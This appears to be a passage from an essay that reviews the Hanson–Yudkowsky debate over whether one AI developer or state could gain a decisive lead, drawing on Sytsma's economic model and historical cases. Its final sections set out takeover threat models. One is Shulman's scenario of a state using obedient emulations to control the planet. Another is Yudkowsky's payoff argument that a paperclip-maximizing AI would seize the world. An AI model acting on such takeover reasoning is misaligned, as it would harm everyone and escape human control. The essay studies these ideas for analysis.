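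Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. A company is better coordinated than a country and could more easily avoid deals that gave away its technology, but it would start with much less capital. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital, such as factories and machines, at about $400 trillion. A company that began with $1 trillion and had nine months before a rival matched its AI would have to double its capital every month to overtake everyone else. Davidson first thought this unlikely, then decided it was somewhat more plausible because the nine months should start after the rapid acceleration in AI research had ended, when the company's AI would be better at designing machines that make more machines.

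### When does a lead feed itself?

Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American research organization RAND, builds copying into the equations of *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), whereas Davidson treats it as an objection to his model. Sytsma wanted to know when the forces that help a follower catch up are stronger than those that push the leader further ahead. He says a leader has a decisive economic advantage when feedback keeps widening the gap until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

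This claim is about wealth, and Sytsma says it does not imply the power to coerce anyone. The American economy is already about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but the United States still cannot dictate to North Korea's government, which has nuclear weapons.

The model has two blocs and follows three gaps between them. The technology gap is how much better the leader's AI is, the deployment gap is how much more widely its economy uses AI, and the hardware gap is how much more computing capacity it has. Sytsma measures each gap as a logarithm, so a gap of 0.1 means that the leader is about 10% ahead and a gap of 1 means that it is 2.7 times ahead. If there is enough hardware, the first two gaps change each year as follows, once any initial head start has faded:

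change in technology gap = λₓ × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λ_z × deployment gap

The two λs describe how each gap changes on its own. They are negative when the follower catches up by copying the technology or adopting it more widely. β is how much the leader learns from using its AI on a large scale, and ρ is how much people increase their use of AI when it improves.

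Small gaps close if two conditions hold. First, λₓ + λ_z is negative, which means the gaps tend to close when nothing else is happening. Second, λₓ × λ_z is greater than β × ρ.

The second condition is easier to understand with the deployment gap held at 1. Learning adds to the technology gap while copying reduces it, and the two balance when the technology gap is β divided by the size of λₓ. A technology gap of that size would support a deployment gap of βρ/(λₓλ_z). The lead grows if this ratio is more than 1 and dies out if it is less than 1, because each trip around the loop then returns a smaller gap. The ratio works like Yudkowsky's k for chains of improvements, except that it also accounts for copying, which reduces the lead.

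Suppose the leader is 0.1 ahead in both technology and deployment, and the follower closes 20% of each gap per year by copying. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the loop adds back 10% a year, so each gap shrinks by 10% a year. If both are 0.2, the gaps stay the same. If both are 0.3, the loop adds back 30% and each gap grows by 10% a year, even though the follower copies just as quickly.

When investment adjusts quickly, the income gap is the sum of the two gaps, so the leader starts out about 22% richer. After 20 years, without any AI improving itself, the leader is only 3% richer in the first case but more than four times as rich in the second.

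A shortage of hardware at first holds the leader back by limiting how much AI it can run. But a richer country can spend more on data centers, run more AI, learn from the experience and become richer still. If this loop is strong enough, the shortage ends up protecting the leader from poorer competitors. Sytsma's condition for the gaps to close is then λₓ(λₕ + μ) > βμ, where λₕ is the rate at which the follower closes the hardware gap and μ is how strongly extra income widens it. If the follower closes 20% of the technology and hardware gaps each year and μ is 0.05, the gaps widen once β is above 0.6.

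When investment is slow, better technology takes longer to make the leader richer. This gives the follower some time, but if the feedback loop between wealth and technology is unstable, the lead still grows.

### Four thousand runs

Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months before it faded, and investment adjusted either quickly or slowly. Each run covered 20 years.

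The parameters made gaps close in about a fifth of the runs and widen in the rest. Depending on the head start and the speed of investment, the leader ended up at least a hundred times as rich as the follower in roughly 40% to 60% of runs. To reach that ratio from equality, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year for 20 years. In runs where the gap was widening but had not reached a hundredfold, the leader was on average only about 30% richer at the end.

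A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more common but hardly changed the proportion of runs in which the gaps closed. The size of the first lead affected how far apart the blocs were after 20 years, but the feedback determined whether the gap was growing or shrinking. Not all of these leads were small. At the top of the range, a 24-month head start could make the leader about seven times better in a single dimension before the feedback took over.

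Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% involved self-reinforcing progress at the frontier, where better AI helps the leader build better AI faster than the follower can copy it. In Sytsma's shorter online summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the other 82 runs reached that gap through accumulation alone. Investment in hardware drove 80 of them. The loop between deployment and learning was enough by itself in only two, because the leader usually ran short of hardware before the gap became extreme. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and 14.5 years without it.

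These percentages are shares of the parameter ranges that Sytsma chose, not probabilities that one country will become dominant. They depend heavily on those ranges, especially the one for λₓ, which runs from −0.30 to 0.50. When λₓ is positive, the technology gap widens by itself, which in this model always makes the blocs diverge. About 62% of values drawn evenly from the range are positive, so more than half of the runs already included the assumption that contributes most to a hundredfold gap. Roughly three quarters of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about one in twenty of the others.

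The upper limit of 0.50 comes from estimates of how much automation could speed up AI software. Sytsma assumed that progress would become four times faster, that half of this progress would matter to the economy, and that the leader would keep a quarter of the speed-up after others had copied what they could. The last figure is a guess, and Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about how much the leader would keep. If the leader kept only a tenth, the upper limit would be about 0.2, and about 41% of draws would be positive.

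Some evidence suggests that AI research could accelerate itself. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) discuss estimates of r, the return to research effort. Once AI does all AI research, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Estimates from past progress in three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed that high and nothing else held progress back, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

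Other constraints may well hinder this process, since experiments need computing power, training a model can take three months or more, and some research tasks may remain hard to automate. Chan and colleagues conclude that automation has not yet raised productivity enough to start an explosion, but is probably getting close. They think a state could use an explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, but that the spread of technology could also preserve a balance. An r above 1 would mean that the leader's own research accelerates. Sytsma's λₓ is positive only if that research also accelerates faster than the follower can copy the results.

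### What the follower can do

Sytsma also tested whether the follower, acting once the leader is five times as rich, could stop a lead that was heading for a hundredfold gap. In one strategy, the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and makes it harder for the leader to improve its AI and build data centers. In the other, the follower tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and purchasing rules.

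The first strategy worked well against leads that grew by accumulation. A medium-strength version prevented a hundredfold gap in about two thirds of those runs, and a strong version did so in 93%, though there were only about 80 such runs. When the leader's progress was self-reinforcing, even the strong version succeeded in only about 12% of runs. Keeping the leader out of markets did little in either case.

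Acting earlier helped, particularly against self-reinforcing progress. In that case, strong restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap about a quarter of the time if the follower imposed them while the gap was still small. Sytsma goes further in the summary, writing that weak early responses consistently worked better than strong late ones. For leads that grew by accumulation, the timing of strong restrictions mattered less.

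Part of this result follows from how Sytsma represented the policies. The medium restrictions lower λₓ by 0.04. If λₓ starts at 0.25, the middle of its positive range, it falls to 0.21, and the technology gap keeps widening by itself. A policy that closed off more of the leader's advantage could do better. It is also unclear how a country with a fifth of the leader's income would impose restrictions on the leader, unless it controlled something essential to the leader, such as a crucial step in making chips.

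The follower may also have an advantage that the simulations leave out, because a follower that is far behind has more to copy and more to gain from copying it. In Sytsma's equations, the follower closes the same percentage of the gap each year, however large the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if this percentage rose as the gap grew, fewer leads would start to widen, and those that did would eventually level off at a very large gap instead of growing forever.

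The final gap could be fairly modest. In the earlier example with β and ρ at 0.3, the leader's advantage grew because the loop added 30% to each gap every year while catching up removed only 20%. If the rate of catching up instead rose by ten percentage points each time the leader's advantage became 2.7 times larger, the two forces would balance when the leader was 2.7 times ahead in both technology and deployment. The leader would then stay about seven times as rich as the follower.

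## The case that technological leads stay small and fade

Nobody has measured the numbers that determine whether followers in AI copy faster than leaders improve. Robin Hanson relies instead on the record of earlier technologies. He finds that leaders have rarely got far ahead and that the main reasons for this have grown stronger over time.

### UberTool and the man who came closest

Hanson's thought experiment about an imaginary firm, UberTool, starts from the fact that people use tools to make other tools. Where these chains form short, strong loops, a whole set of tools can improve quickly together. Hanson called this a storm of mutual improvement and thought that most storms soon run out. By his count, no more than three in human history were large and lasting enough to change how fast the world economy grows. An investor in UberTool would have to believe that one firm could start another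 storm that large and keep it to itself.

Hanson saw Engelbart as an ideal candidate. Engelbart published his plan in 1962 and then led a skilled team for years. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a working system with email, video conferencing and a mouse. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Its ideas stayed influential long afterward, but the team displaced almost nobody, and its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools.

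Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to watch a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Engelbart already had many of the key insights but, according to the account in Hanson and Yudkowsky, he lacked the thousands of small insights that make a tool effective. These usually accumulate in a large community of people who build and use the tool. Hanson then asked why anyone who found the UberTool story implausible should believe the same story about a small team of AI minds.

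Engelbart is a single case, and he wasn't trying to take over anything. He showed his work publicly, so his career is weak evidence of what a secretive team could have done. The source of the small insights also matters. A firm that could run a million copies of an AI researcher might produce them by itself if they come from long thought. But if they come from people using the tool in hospitals and tax offices, the firm needs customers, who get to see the product.

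### What widens the gap between competitors

A few days later, in a post called *Friendliness Factors*, Hanson considered more generally what determines how far ahead the best competitor gets. He imagined several firms making the next lawnmower or cell phone and listed about fifteen factors that affect how much better the best product will be than the second best or the average.

Firms with very unequal resources will perform very unequally, and more so if winning one round helps a firm win the next. The first firm to arrive gains a further advantage if it can seize something valuable for much less than it is worth. Competitors' results also vary more when they work longer or spend more before anyone compares their products.

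Adding competitors shrinks the leader's margin over its closest rival but widens its margin over the average firm. If each firm's product gets a random score between 0 and 100, the best of four firms will score about 80 on average and the second best about 60. With nine firms, they will score about 90 and 80. The leader's margin over its closest rival falls from about 20 points to 10, while its margin over the average firm, which scores 50 in both cases, grows from about 30 to 40.

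Hanson's later case rests largely on another factor, lumpy design. A design is lumpy if its quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. Suppose firms get each choice right half the time, and a product's quality is the share of choices its maker got right. If four choices matter, one firm in sixteen will get them all right and make a product twice as good as the average. If a hundred choices matter, the average firm gets 50 right, and fewer than one firm in 500 gets 65 or more right.

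Other factors narrow the gap between competitors. When information leaks, rivals copy the best product, and shared standards help them understand what they copied. When firms buy inputs from each other, some of the winner's gains go to the rivals that supply it. Antitrust law can stop a few firms from winning too much, although laws that prevent firms from sharing standards or inputs have the opposite effect. Firms that own large stakes in each other have less to lose if another one wins, so they share more information. Several firms can also survive if each finds its own niche, which is harder when buyers all want the product everyone else uses.

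Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added some of his own. He thought that competitors with very different designs would vary more in quality. He expected people to share more if they had similar values and saw the rewards as a matter of degree, and less if each hoped to be the first to win a single, all-important prize. He also thought that binding agreements to divide the proceeds would keep competitors more equal afterward.

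He thought the most important addition was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term, and he didn't see why AIs would gain more from earlier wins than human teams with tools do.

The list has no weights, so it can't be used to predict which factor will prevail when they conflict. They conflicted in the case of the airplane, whose design was very lumpy. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had far more money than Orville and Wilbur Wright, who made bicycles in Ohio. But the Wrights, unlike Langley, had worked out how a pilot could control a machine in the air. They flew in December 1903, nine days after Langley's machine fell into the Potomac. By October 1905 they could fly 24 miles, when nobody else could fly an airplane at all. They then stopped flying for more than two years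 to protect their secrets while they looked for buyers.

Most of the other factors worked against the Wrights. Europeans had already read about the brothers' gliders and could buy light engines from specialist firms. In August 1908 Wilbur Wright flew in public near Le Mans. A year later Henri Farman flew 112 miles at Reims, farther than either brother had flown. When American pilots went to war in France in 1917 and 1918, they flew mostly French and British designs. The Wrights had been several years ahead, but they sold no airplanes for most of that time because they would not let buyers see the machine.

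Hanson did not think the factors would always keep leads small. Like Yudkowsky, he thought brain emulation could arrive fairly smoothly if people worked out how to do it before computers were cheap enough. But if one group made the last modeling breakthrough when computers already cost far less than human wages, that group could gain enormous wealth and use it however it liked. His estimate of less than 1% applied only to hand-coded AI.

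### Why forecasters expect too much self-sufficiency

During the debate Hanson reposted parts of his 1999 essay *Dreams of Autarky*. Autarky is economic self-sufficiency, and Hanson thinks it appeals to people because humans evolved in small tribes that made nearly everything they used. He suspects that people still picture their ideal community that way and have not accepted how much they now depend on strangers.

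Hanson found the same picture in many forecasts. Enthusiasts for space travel imagined colonies that would supply almost all their own materials and energy, though such colonies would be easier to build under the sea or in Antarctica, where hardly anyone wants to build them. Others imagined that people would keep a separate digital identity for each of their relationships. Hanson expected employers to ask for more than the identity kept for work, and thought that one small leak could connect the identities. Drexler's nanofactory was a single device that would have to handle quality control, waste and error recovery by itself, which Hanson thought would take far better AI than anyone had.

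For one small group to suddenly overtake the world, progress in its field would have to depend only on advances in that field, which the group could keep making at will. That progress would also have to be enough to give the group power over everything else. Hanson accepted that small isolated groups were becoming more capable, but argued that small groups with access to the world's goods and ideas were too, and were still far ahead.

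Yudkowsky replied that nanotechnology would change the incentives. A process that repeats a trillion times has to run without human attention, as the inside of a computer chip does, so he expected people to disappear gradually from production. Hanson agreed that automation would probably increase step by step, but pointed out that an automated factory can still import its parts. Different groups might each automate one stage of production and ship the results to each other.

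Yudkowsky also pointed out that although sending information costs almost nothing, the typical computer of 2008 did its hard calculations on its own processor instead of sending them to distant specialized machines. This was a good point at the time, but it is much weaker now because people who use AI mostly send their requests to remote data centers full of specialized chips, which a few companies design and even fewer can manufacture.

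People may like the idea of self-sufficiency for bad reasons and still be right about nanofactories, so a psychological explanation for their forecast can't show that it is false. Hanson's comparison with connected groups is more useful, because an isolated group has to do better than everyone who trades, not just better than it did before. Similarly, in Davidson's model, a bloc that cuts itself off can outgrow the rest of the world only if it starts with more than half of world output.

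### Lumpy, broad and secret

Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels predicted that capitalism would concentrate each industry under one monopolist, and that the monopolists would merge until a few giant firms ran everything. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson compares this prediction with the fear that a few powerful AI systems will take over the world. Economists who study why some firms grow large have found that a firm does better to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its main decisions, or when a contract with an outsider is hard to write. Otherwise it usually does better to buy. Most scholars therefore don't expect unregulated firms to become huge.

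Hanson wrote the piece in response to Eric Drexler, who had proposed that advanced AI could consist of many separate services, such as translating a text or testing a program. Many firms could supply these services, and each service would be too narrow to be much of a danger. Even learning to do a task would be a separate service from doing it. Drexler's argument is about lumpy tasks, which are done much less efficiently when divided among several systems, whereas Hanson's is about lumpy innovation.

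Drexler's critics thought a single system would do better. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued from recent machine learning that a system trained to do a whole task outperforms one that people assemble from parts. Hanson replied that even the best learning systems had a lot of internal structure and that larger ones would need more.

The critics have so far been largely right that one system can do many tasks. One large language model can now translate, write software and answer legal questions. But several companies sell such models, so no single company controls all these tasks.

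Hanson gave a shorter version of his case in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for the online magazine Quillette. He wrote that most innovation in human and biological history had been incremental, even in periods as fast as the Industrial Revolution. He expected many organizations to supply many AIs, with several similarly good ones in each area. A sudden takeover by one AI would need an advance that came in one very large step, improved a wide range of abilities and stayed secret within one project for a long time. Each of these is rare, and Hanson thought all three together much rarer. For the AI to turn against its owners, other conditions would also have to hold, such as a radical change in its goals that the owners failed to notice. He put the chance of all of this happening at well under 1%.

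How rarely an advance has all three properties depends on whether they are connected. Suppose that one advance in twenty has each of them. If they are unrelated, one advance in 8,000 has all three. But a discovery that made AI much better at AI research would probably improve many abilities quickly. If half of all broad advances were lumpy, and a fifth of those stayed secret, one advance in 200 would have all three. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show why the argument is weakest for self-improving AI, the case Yudkowsky had in mind.

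Two of the conditions may also be stricter than necessary. A secret only has to last until its owner is too far ahead to catch, which could be a short time if growth were fast enough. And an advance does not have to be broad if it produces a decisive weapon.

Hanson had earlier proposed a way to test whether AI research is unusually lumpy. In most academic fields, a few papers get a great many citations and most get few, and this distribution is almost the same across fields once each paper's count is divided by its field's average. If AI progress came in larger lumps than progress elsewhere, the top AI papers should get an unusually large share of their field's citations, but Hanson expected that they did not.

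He noticed a weakness in the test himself. Researchers may cite papers by rank, so the best paper of the year would get the same share of citations whether it was slightly or vastly better than the rest. Citations can also miss thresholds. Many small advances led to the first atomic bomb, but a nuclear explosion wasn't possible until the last pieces were in place.

The two men also disagreed about AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind announced in 2017. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and soon surpassed programs that had studied them. Yudkowsky took this as strong evidence for his view. Hanson replied that one big advance, like one large earthquake, should not much change estimates of how often such events happen, although two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

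Yudkowsky complained that nobody might discover Hanson was wrong until the world was ending. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, Hanson argued that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, partly because people would know more about the problem later. Waiting is sensible if dangerous systems develop gradually out of weaker ones, but otherwise clearer evidence may come too late to use.

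### How often technologies jump

Researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in nearly forty historical trends, including the size of ships, the span of bridges and the power of explosives. In 2020 they reported ten events that each advanced a trend by at least a century's worth of progress at its earlier rate. Most of the trends therefore had no jump that large. The researchers had also sought out trends where they suspected a jump, so such jumps are probably rarer than their sample suggests.

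The ten events still make it hard to dismiss jumps as flukes. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first intercontinental missile, the atomic bomb and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858. Nobody built a longer one for about forty years, but it lost money as a passenger ship and did not give its owners control of the sea.

The list also includes a material that loses all electrical resistance at a record high temperature. The physicists who found it in 1987 published the result, and laboratories around the world were soon making it too. These cases fit Hanson's claim that lumpy advances are seldom also broad and secret. The two weapons fit it less well, since a narrow advance in weaponry can matter to everyone.

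Trends of this kind measure how much the best example improved, so learning how far one competitor got ahead of another requires looking at particular competitors. A jump that everybody can copy within a month leaves no lasting lead, while a country could build a large lead through steady progress that others failed to match.

### Britain's industrial lead

Britain was the first country to industrialize, and it tried to keep its methods to itself. In 1719 Parliament made it illegal to recruit British craftsmen to work abroad, and in 1774 it banned the export of important textile machines. Neither law worked well. Samuel Slater, who had learned the business in an English mill that used Richard Arkwright's spinning machinery, sailed for America in 1789. By the end of 1790 he was spinning cotton by water power in Rhode Island, with machines he had largely reconstructed from memory. William Cockerill,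 a mechanic from Lancashire, was building spinning machines in what is now Belgium by 1799. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the remaining restrictions on machinery in 1843.

Arkwright had opened his first water-powered mill in 1771, so Slater was about twenty years behind. Britain's lead in industry as a whole lasted much longer. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain's share of world manufacturing rose from about 4% in 1800 to 23% in 1880, then fell to 14% in 1913, when the United States had 32%.

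Britain's industrial lead kept growing for most of a century, so it was not small, though Hanson can fairly point out that the secrets leaked, the lead ended and Britain never ruled the other industrial powers. Britain also used its industry against countries that had none. Steam-powered gunboats helped it defeat China in the war of 1839 to 1842, and by the early twentieth century its empire covered nearly a quarter of the world's land. The other industrial powers could copy British machines because they had mechanics, capital and governments that British forces did not control. A country without these could fall far behind even after the designs leaked.

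### Why wide adoption can matter more than being first

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains the rise and decline of economic powers differently. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which improve work in many industries but take decades to spread. The country that spreads them most widely pulls ahead, even if it did not invent them. Ding argues against the common view that a country gets ahead by inventing the most important new products and dominating the industries that make them.

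Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain's advantage lay less in its best scientists than in its many mechanics, who could install and adapt iron machinery across the economy. In the late nineteenth century, Germany dominated the new chemical industry and sold most of the world's synthetic dyes. The United States nevertheless became the leading economy, because its factories adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts more widely and its colleges trained large numbers of ordinary engineers. In the 1980s, many Americans feared that Japan would overtake them after its companies took the lead in memory chips and consumer electronics. Japan did not overtake the United States, which Ding attributes partly to the wider use of computers in the American economy.

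If the pattern holds for AI, the first laboratory to build a powerful system gains less than either side of the takeoff debate assumes. Its country would still have to train people and reorganize work, and another country might do this better. But the pattern rests on only three cases, all involving technologies that needed workers with new skills. An AI system that could install and operate itself would remove much of the delay that gave followers a chance to catch up.

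Ding's argument also only partly supports the idea that leads fade. The United States overtook Britain as the world's largest economy more than a century ago and has held that position since. In Sytsma's model, wide adoption is part of one of the loops that can make a lead grow. A country could therefore lose the race to invent AI and still become dominant by using it more.

### Brains or Engelbart

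Hanson accepted that extreme inequality sometimes happens. Today's form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth, and humans left chimpanzees far behind. Farming and industry produced milder inequality among competitors. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to how easily innovations leak to others. A useful gene in early humans could not spread to chimpanzees, because different species can hardly exchange genes, so the improvement spread only as humans did. But ideas can pass between groups of people through imitation and conversation.

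The shifts to farming and to industry also gave people time to copy. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson wrote that the shift to farming took a few millennia and the shift to industry a few centuries. Each was quick compared with the period before it, but lasted many generations. Even so, rivalry was milder mainly among farmers or among industrial countries. Hunters often lost their land to farmers.

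Yudkowsky thought the human brain was a better precedent for AI than Engelbart. To show why, he wrote an imaginary conversation, set before civilization, between two observers who have never seen intelligence at work. The believer expects humans to design complex machines within centuries. The skeptic answers that nothing like this has ever happened, that chimpanzees share 95% of human genes and so should be 95% as good at trading ideas, and that no species prospers without the rest of its ecosystem. The skeptic's arguments resemble Hanson's, and they would have led to the wrong conclusion.

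The story is effective, but Yudkowsky wrote it knowing how things turned out. An equally confident believer in 1968 could have promised great things for Engelbart. Hanson replied by asking why, in a world with many AIs, a discovery made by one wouldn't soon spread to the others.

Yudkowsky's answer was mostly that humans could not install a better cortex or faster neurons, even if AIs traded improvements with each other. This is a serious objection to the idea that humans will keep up with AI, since the barrier would resemble the one between humans and chimpanzees, but it does not show that one company's AI will pull ahead of another's. To show that, Yudkowsky needs his other claims, that AI systems differ too much to share improvements or that one of them grows too fast for the others to copy.

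They also disagreed about how far the past can be a guide. Yudkowsky accepted that past results are usually the best guide to a new case of a familiar kind, because people tend to be too optimistic about their own plans. But he thought this method failed when the causes changed. Human engineers, who all thought at about the same speed, produced the historical pace of technology. If minds that ran a million times faster replaced them, he would expect faster progress whatever the old trend had been, though he did not think he could say how much faster.

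Hanson put the chance that his series of growth periods would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. That is a lot of doubt, and the trend rests on very few cases. Farming and industry are only two examples of a great transition among people who could copy each other. A standard rule for small samples, which starts from complete ignorance, estimates the chance that the next outcome will be extreme by adding one to the number of extreme outcomes so far and dividing by the number of cases plus two. With no extreme outcomes in two cases, the estimate is one in four. It would fall to 1% only after 98 cases without an extreme outcome.

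Hanson's confidence must therefore come mostly from the much larger record of ordinary inventions. That record is good evidence about ordinary advances in AI but weaker evidence about AI that improves itself, because no earlier invention could invent things. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who expects AI to transform work gradually, allows for the same exception. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he says his view of AI as a normal technology holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He also denies that any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work.

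Hanson's own growth forecast is a further difficulty for the claim that leads stay small. In 2008 he expected the economy to double every week to every month after the next great transition. Slater's twenty-year lag left America only moderately behind because British output took longer than that to double. If output doubled every month, a follower just three months behind would have one eighth of the leader's output.

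## Hanson's case against total tech wars and Yudkowsky's reply

Hanson wrote "Total Tech Wars" after a week of argument about brain emulation, much of it in comments that he and Yudkowsky reprint. He could be wrong about the size of leads and still be right that treating a technology as a fight for survival can start such a fight.

### What provoked the post

Hanson described a future in which firms developed brain emulations and sold their labor, mainly for profit. Carl Shulman, a guest author in the debate, expected governments to intervene. Cheap emulations would push wages below what a human needs to live on and upset the military balance, so he thought any American or Chinese president who understood this would nationalize the firm that developed them.

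Shulman then described what a state with a head start might do. It could scan only skilled people whose loyalty it trusted, test some of the copies to destruction, and regularly replace the rest with saved versions to keep their loyalties from drifting. Some copies would control the state's military robots and watch its population. Others would work on improving themselves, at a thousand or even a million times human speed, until the state could extend its control to the whole planet. He thought social democrats or libertarians might try this too, not just a Stalin, if they expected somebody worse to get the chance otherwise.

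Hanson answered that firms seeking profit would choose people for their skills and sanity, and that copies of the same person would quarrel, as twins do. Shulman replied with a post about eviction in Hanson's future, where most emulations earn barely enough to rent the computers they run on. If millions of them are copies of a programmer called Alice, and someone trains a cheaper programmer called Bob, the Alices can no longer pay their rent and the owner of the computers deletes them. Human investors can keep their wealth only if the Alices accept being deleted. Shulman argued that anyone who could make emulations that obedient could also use them to take over the world.

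Hanson later mentioned a possibility that weakens this argument. An emulation might be only mildly upset at its own death if many recent copies of it were still alive. It might then accept eviction even if it would not obey every other order.

At the time he was less patient. He compared Shulman's comments to the rants of Dr. Strangelove and wrote a parody in which a speaker warns that the enemy is completely united, only pretends to be peaceful, and will exploit any disagreement on our side. Shulman said he had proposed nothing of the kind. He thought an unstable arms race over a "winner-take-all technology" could be resolved either by treaties with inspections or by trust in the leading developer's motives, and he preferred treaties.

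James Miller, an economist and the other guest author, expected the American and Chinese militaries to end up in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would prefer that everyone develop emulations slowly and safely, but each would do better by rushing, whatever the other did. Hanson commented that there did not have to be a race, and that he would have to write a post about this.

Yudkowsky's story about uploads and a one-day lead was the last thing to provoke Hanson's argument. Yudkowsky wrote that the leading state could publish its method and let everyone else catch up, but it would have to trust that none of its partners was hiding a trick that made uploads run ten times faster.

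### The argument in steps

Hanson's post makes an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Every new technology helps some people more than others and leaves some worse off. Anyone can therefore describe it as a contest between opponents.
2. Anyone can describe a contest as a total war. People who believe that the other side will settle for nothing less than complete victory have reason to give up cooperation, dissent and luxury and put everything into growth and fighting.
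3. A total war exists exactly when a substantial group believes that it does. There may be no shooting for years, because the best strategy may be to build up an economy and turn it into military power only at the end. Others who see a powerful group doing this may have to do the same.
4. People could therefore fight a total war over any big technology if they expected one. Someone who claims that a particular technology is special needs evidence about the technology itself, beyond the fact that people might fight over it.

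Hanson accepted that a sudden breakthrough in brain emulation, the largest disruption he could foresee, could make one group enormously rich. If that group thought it was in a total war, it might refuse to work with anyone and turn its breakthrough into an overwhelming military advantage. But he thought the danger came from that belief, because winners in a system of peace and property rarely use their gains to hurt others. He hoped that firms making emulations would seek profits and let themselves depend on each other, because each expected the others to do the same.

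The claim that belief is enough to create a total war is too strong, because the effect of belief depends on what each side can gain. Suppose two countries must each decide whether to share a technology or arm themselves with it. If both share, each gets 10. If both arm, each gets 3. If only one arms, it gets 8 and the other gets nothing. A country then does better to share if it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to share. Alarming talk that lowers its estimate from 70% to 50% could start an arms race that neither country wanted.

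But if a country that arms alone gets 1,000 instead of 8, it does better to arm no matter what it expects the other to do. This arms race results from the payoffs rather than from alarming talk, so reassuring talk will not prevent it. An agreement with inspections still might, because inspectors could catch a country arming before it gained anything by doing so. Hanson was thinking of cases like the first, while Shulman and Yudkowsky thought that the technology itself would create the second kind. Yudkowsky similarly replied that prophecies can fulfill themselves only in a steep landscape, where sharing keeps the leader from pulling away.

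Miller objected to relying on the fact that wars have become rare. He thought they were rare mostly because they were no longer profitable. He said that among the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon, more than a third of men died in warfare. If a new technology made conquest profitable again, the recent peace would be a poor guide to the future. Hanson agreed that war could sometimes be beneficial, but wanted reasons to think it would be in the case they were discussing.

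Hanson also advised people not to take someone's discussion of a total tech war as strong evidence that the person intends to fight one, and to avoid talking in ways that would give others good reason to think they intend to fight one themselves. When Yudkowsky asked whether some true statements were "forbidden to speak", Hanson said he did not want to forbid the subject. But he thought governments were already too ready to see technology as a war. They had wasted money on projects meant to win some race for their region, and they overestimated both the advantage of being first and the harm of letting others lead.

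### Why uncertainty favors the side that is behind

Hanson also explained why a big technological change can frighten the leader in a contest even if it doesn't favor the other side. Such a change makes the result less predictable, and someone who expects to win has more to lose from surprises.

Suppose the leader expects to finish 10 points ahead, and the final margin follows a bell curve centered on 10. The standard deviation measures how widely the possible margins spread, and about two thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of the average.

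| Standard deviation | Leader wins | Follower wins | Follower wins by 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 2% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 84% | 16% | 2% |
| 20 | 69% | 31% | 16% |
| 40 | 60% | 40% | 31% |

If the expected lead stays at 10 points but the standard deviation rises from 5 to 20, the leader's chance of winning falls from about 98% to 69%. No amount of uncertainty would make the follower the favorite, but it now has about a 31% chance of winning. That includes about a one in six chance of winning by at least 10 points, the margin it had expected to lose by.

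The leading country therefore has a reason to slow the technology down or control it, while its rival has a reason to hurry. This also makes it harder for the two to trust each other, because if the leader warns that a technology is dangerous, the rival may suspect that it is only protecting its position.

The calculation holds the expected lead constant, but a country with more researchers and computers might expect the change to widen its lead as well. With a standard deviation of 20, it would need an expected lead of 40 points to get its 98% chance back. Miller hoped for something like this, an American lead so large that China would not try to catch up and the United States could go slowly.

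The leader's chances fall in the same way even if the technology is not winner-take-all and the prize is only a temporary advantage in trade. This supports Hanson's claim that governments can come to fear a technology without any evidence that it would let someone dominate the world.

### Why an AI might use its advantage

Yudkowsky replied in the comments the same day and again on November 30 in "Singletons Rule OK". He thought that technologies like AI were naturally winner-take-all, that this situation could arise without anyone making a mistake, and that getting out of it would take special effort, if it was possible at all. But he also thought some possible minds, given the option of ruling the world, would not kill anyone, tell people how to live, or even meddle in secret.

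Yudkowsky expected most AIs to be different if their makers had not carefully given them humane goals. He imagined an AI that wanted only to make paper clips and had found a way to dominate the world before anyone else. Measured by how well each result served that goal, sharing its technology and trading might be worth 10, while taking over would be worth 1,000 because the AI could then use everything, including the atoms in people's bodies. He thought the AI would obviously choose to take over, unless an earlier agreement still bound it.

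The gap between the payoffs is so large that the AI would not need to be confident of success. If failure left it with nothing, it would do better to try as long as its chance of success was above 1%. It might wait if its chances were improving, but not because it valued trade.

The size of the gap depends on the AI's goal, though. Suppose an AI wants only to keep one factory running well. Trade might be worth 10 to it, and ruling the world might be worth 10.1 because it would remove a few remaining risks to the factory. The AI would then need to be about 99% sure of success to justify an attempt. Yudkowsky's argument therefore works best for goals that more resources can always advance, such as making paper clips.

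Hanson agreed that an "unfriendly" AI would fight if the word meant that the AI saw itself in a total war, but he wanted a clearer definition. He also asked why anyone should assume an AI would be completely selfish merely because nobody had designed it to be friendly.
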